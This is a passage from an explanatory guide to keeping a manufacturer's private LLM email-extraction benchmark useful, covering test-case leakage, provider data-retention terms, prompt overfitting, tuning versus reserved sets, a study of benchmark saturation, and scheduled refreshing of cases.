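The manufacturer will want to reuse its email test cases when later models are released. By then, the cases may have leaked into a model's training data, the manufacturer may have tuned its prompt to fit them, or every model may pass them all.

### How cases leak

A leak matters because it usually helps only one of the two models. If test emails and their correct records appear on the web in March 2027, a model trained in 2026 can't have seen them, but a later candidate may have. With 200 emails worth half a point each, a candidate that has memorised four it would otherwise always fail gains a two-point lead over an equally good model.

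Publishing the cases, for example as samples in a blog post, is the surest way to leak them. As *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out, people also post solutions to published benchmarks, so leaving out the answers may not help for long. Putting the cases in a public code repository also publishes them, and deleting the file later doesn't remove it from the project's history or from other people's copies.

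The team can still explain its method in public. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it measures this. The manufacturer could describe its seeds, checker and decision rule, and write a few new emails as examples.

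Cases copied from a public benchmark were never private. *The Eval Ceiling* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that they are the first in a private set to stop telling models apart.

Every test also sends cases to the companies that run the models. Truong and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where candidates can remember only a few of the questions. A model's provider receives the full text of each question and could store it. In an ordinary run the provider gets the email and the prompt, while the correct record stays with the manufacturer. But some other steps send the record too:

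- asking an LLM judge to compare an answer with the correct one
- uploading the whole test to a provider's evaluation tool
- opening the answer file in an AI coding assistant
- asking a language model to write an email that expresses a given record

The manufacturer produced 80 of its 160 generated cases in the last way. This is another reason to use generators from developers with no model in the comparison.

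### What providers do with the cases

Businesses that pay for an application programming interface (API), which lets their software call a model, are fairly well protected. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic needs the customer's express permission to train on it, according to *API and data retention*. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts or the model's responses to improve its products.

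Personal chat accounts are riskier. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic does so if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and this includes coding sessions. The main terms in late 2026 were:

| Service | Does the provider train on the content? | How long does it normally keep the content? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer for some features |
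| Claude API | Only with express permission | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini API, paid | Only if the customer shares its logs | 55 days in abuse logs |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | At least 55 days |
| ChatGPT, personal account | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, personal account | If the user allows it | The same, but up to 5 years in training data |

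The 55-day figure comes from Google's usage policies. On the unpaid service, human reviewers may also read what users submit, and Google tells users not to send anything confidential.

Some features keep data for longer. Files and tests that a customer uploads to OpenAI's platform stay there until someone deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of two years for content that its safety systems flag and five years for feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button. Emails about bolts are unlikely to be flagged, but a company's tests of whether models can find security flaws might be.

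Customers with confidential data can ask for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies, but it isn't available for every model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). The rule covers Claude Fable 5.2, and exceptions need Anthropic's express authorisation.

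A provider that logs data for 30 days doesn't necessarily train on it, so the log is mainly a risk to the confidentiality of suppliers' prices. Outsiders can't verify what providers do, but a paid API that follows these terms is a much smaller risk to the benchmark than a public repository. The manufacturer should run its tests from a paid company account, tell staff not to paste cases into personal ones, and check the settings before each test. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that have been on by default for new projects since 26 October 2026. These logs are for the customer's own use, but the customer can choose to share them with Google to help improve its models.

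If someone has already pasted cases into a personal account, changing the setting stops Anthropic from using those chats in future training but doesn't remove them from models it has already trained. The team should stop using those cases for comparisons and write new ones.

### When it doesn't matter how a model got the answer

Carlini instead put his tests on GitHub for anyone to use. He didn't mind if a model had memorised an answer: "I just want the right answer."

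This makes sense when the test questions are a fair sample of what the user will ask later. One of Carlini's tests asks which special method Python uses for the ~ operator. Many programmers have probably asked that, and a model that has memorised a lot of such facts will also be useful for Carlini's next question. But order 4471 in the manufacturer's emails won't come in again, so memorising its delivery date doesn't make a model more useful.

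Publishing the tests weakens the argument even for Carlini's kind of question. Before he published them, a model that knew the answers could probably answer many similar questions. A model trained afterwards may have learned these 100 answers from GitHub and do no better on his next 100 questions. His argument therefore holds for unpublished questions of general knowledge, and for questions the user will ask again in the same form.

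### Tuning a prompt to the test

A team can also spoil its own private set without any leak, by tuning the prompt on the test emails. Suppose the current model misreads "wk 12", so the team adds a line to the prompt, reruns the 200 emails and keeps the line if the score rises. A line explaining that "wk 12" means the Friday of that week will also help with future emails, but one saying that a particular supplier's order numbers always start with 44 may help only with the test.

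Even if every line is sensible, choosing the prompt with the best score favours lucky prompts. Suppose all the prompts are equally good, and each one's score on the test differs from its true pass rate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will then be too high by this much on average:

| Prompts tried | Best score is too high by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
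| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |

After 20 prompts, the error is about as large as the gap between the manufacturer's two models. The real effect is usually smaller, because prompts that differ by one line tend to produce the same mistakes. But a company that has spent months tuning its current model's prompt on the test set has inflated only that model's score, so it may reject a better candidate.

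The remedy is to have a *tuning set* for improving prompts and a *reserved set* for comparing models. Truong and colleagues describe a similar split at Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, where entrants get feedback during the contest but a hidden test set decides the final ranking. The manufacturer could keep the 200 emails as its reserved set and use 60 other old emails for tuning. Anyone can run the tuning emails as often as they like and read every failure.

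The team has to keep each seed and its variants in the same set, or it will be tuning on reworded copies of reserved emails. If the team has already changed the prompt because of failures on some of the 40 seeds, those seeds and their variants belong in the tuning set, and the team should write replacements.

A reasonable limit is to use the reserved set once per candidate, after the team has settled on a prompt for each model. Someone who doesn't write the prompts should keep the set and log each use. That person can read the failures to look for checker errors, but shouldn't tell the prompt writers what went wrong. To retry a losing candidate with a better prompt, the team needs new seeds.

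The two sets together also show how much of a prompt's improvement carries over to other emails. Suppose the company has rewritten its current model's prompt since the last release, and includes the old prompt in the next full test:

| | Tuning set | Reserved set |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 90% | 89% |
| New prompt | 97% | 92% |
| Gain | 7 points | 3 points |

The new prompt is probably better, but more than half of its gain on the tuning set didn't carry over.

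Even a carefully guarded reserved set gradually becomes less reliable with reuse. After several releases, the current model has won several comparisons on the same emails, perhaps partly because it happens to suit them. Testing on new emails removes this advantage, which rerunning the models on the old ones would not do.

### A study of 60 public and private benchmarks

Hiding the test data may do little to keep a benchmark useful, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that appear often in developers' reports. It calls a benchmark "saturated" when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest achievable score. If the scores can't distinguish the top models but those models aren't close to that limit, the benchmark has "stagnated", and a new kind of model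 may separate the scores again.

To measure saturation, the researchers compared the best score with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have identical scores, and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

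That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they would class as low. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although their order hardly changed. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

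The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the top models score only about 79%. By the paper's definition, LiveBench has probably stagnated.

Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age did matter in an analysis that included the other factors. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index falls with the standard error, and more questions make the standard error smaller.

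Hidden test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to give strong evidence either way. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, because luck alone would produce that result about 6% of the time.

The four were also private in a different sense from the manufacturer's set. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that secrecy stops helping once the type of question is widely known, because developers can improve their models on that type. No developer knows that this manufacturer's emails exist or is trying to raise its score on them, so the study gives no reason to publish them.

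The finding about size does apply to the manufacturer, because a set built from 40 seeds can separate only models that differ fairly widely in performance. Age matters too, though for a different reason. Models will get better at reading business emails, so a set that was hard in 2026 may be easy in 2028 even if nobody has ever seen it.

### Keeping the set up to date

Each seed already has a date, so the team can replace the oldest ones on a schedule. If it replaces eight of the 40 seeds every six months, the whole set turns over in two and a half years. At the earlier estimate of two days for 40 seeds, each round of eight takes about three hours. The new seeds should come from a random sample of recent emails, so that they reflect new suppliers and changes in how existing suppliers write.

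Dates also help detect leaks. If a candidate leads by 6 points on emails from 2026 but trails on emails written after its release, the older ones may have been in its training data. Eight new seeds are too few to establish a leak, but that result would be a good reason to write more.

The team needs to remove some cases before they are due for removal. If a supplier stops trading with the company, its unusual date format no longer matters. If the company decides that "delivery date" should mean the day the goods leave, the team has to correct or remove every affected record. But it shouldn't remove cases simply because the current model passes them, since that would bias the test against that model.

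When all the models pass nearly everything, the team can add harder kinds of email, such as threads of six or more messages in which the quantity changes twice. Replacing old emails with equally easy ones won't tell the models apart. As with the rare emails among the seeds, the team should report results on the harder ones separately or weight them by how often such emails arrive.

After any change to the set, old scores can't be compared with new ones. A current model that scored 93% in March and a candidate that scores 91% on a harder set in September could be equally good. This is another reason to rerun the current model beside each candidate, which costs about $20 for 1,000 runs. If the provider plans to withdraw the current model, the team should run it on the newest cases while it is still available.

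Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. The manufacturer could include a small, cheap model in every test and review the whole set whenever that model scores within a point of the best one.

### A solved task or an easy test

If the current model, the candidate and the cheap model all pass at least 99% of their runs, the team can't tell from the scores alone whether the task is nearly solved or the test is too easy. The team needs evidence from outside the test.

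A clerk could take 300 random emails from the past month and fill in the correct records without seeing the model's. At three minutes each, this takes about two days. The team then compares the clerk's records with the current model's. If all 300 match, the model's true error rate is probably below 1%. If nine of the model's records are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, and the benchmark is missing something. If most of the nine come from long threads, for example, the team can add more long threads to the benchmark.

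The cheap model should also process the 300 emails, because it may fail on kinds of email that the current model handles. If it makes no mistakes either, and the company can tolerate an error rate of up to 1%, the task is solved for practical purposes. The best choice is then the cheapest model that passes, after including the cost of switching.

For the manufacturer, that may well be the model it already has. At 2 cents an email, it spends about $240 a year on 12,000 emails, so even a free model would take more than a decade to recoup €3,000 of staff time. Verint's system handles 5.3 million chats a month, so a model that cost one cent less per chat would save it $53,000 a month.
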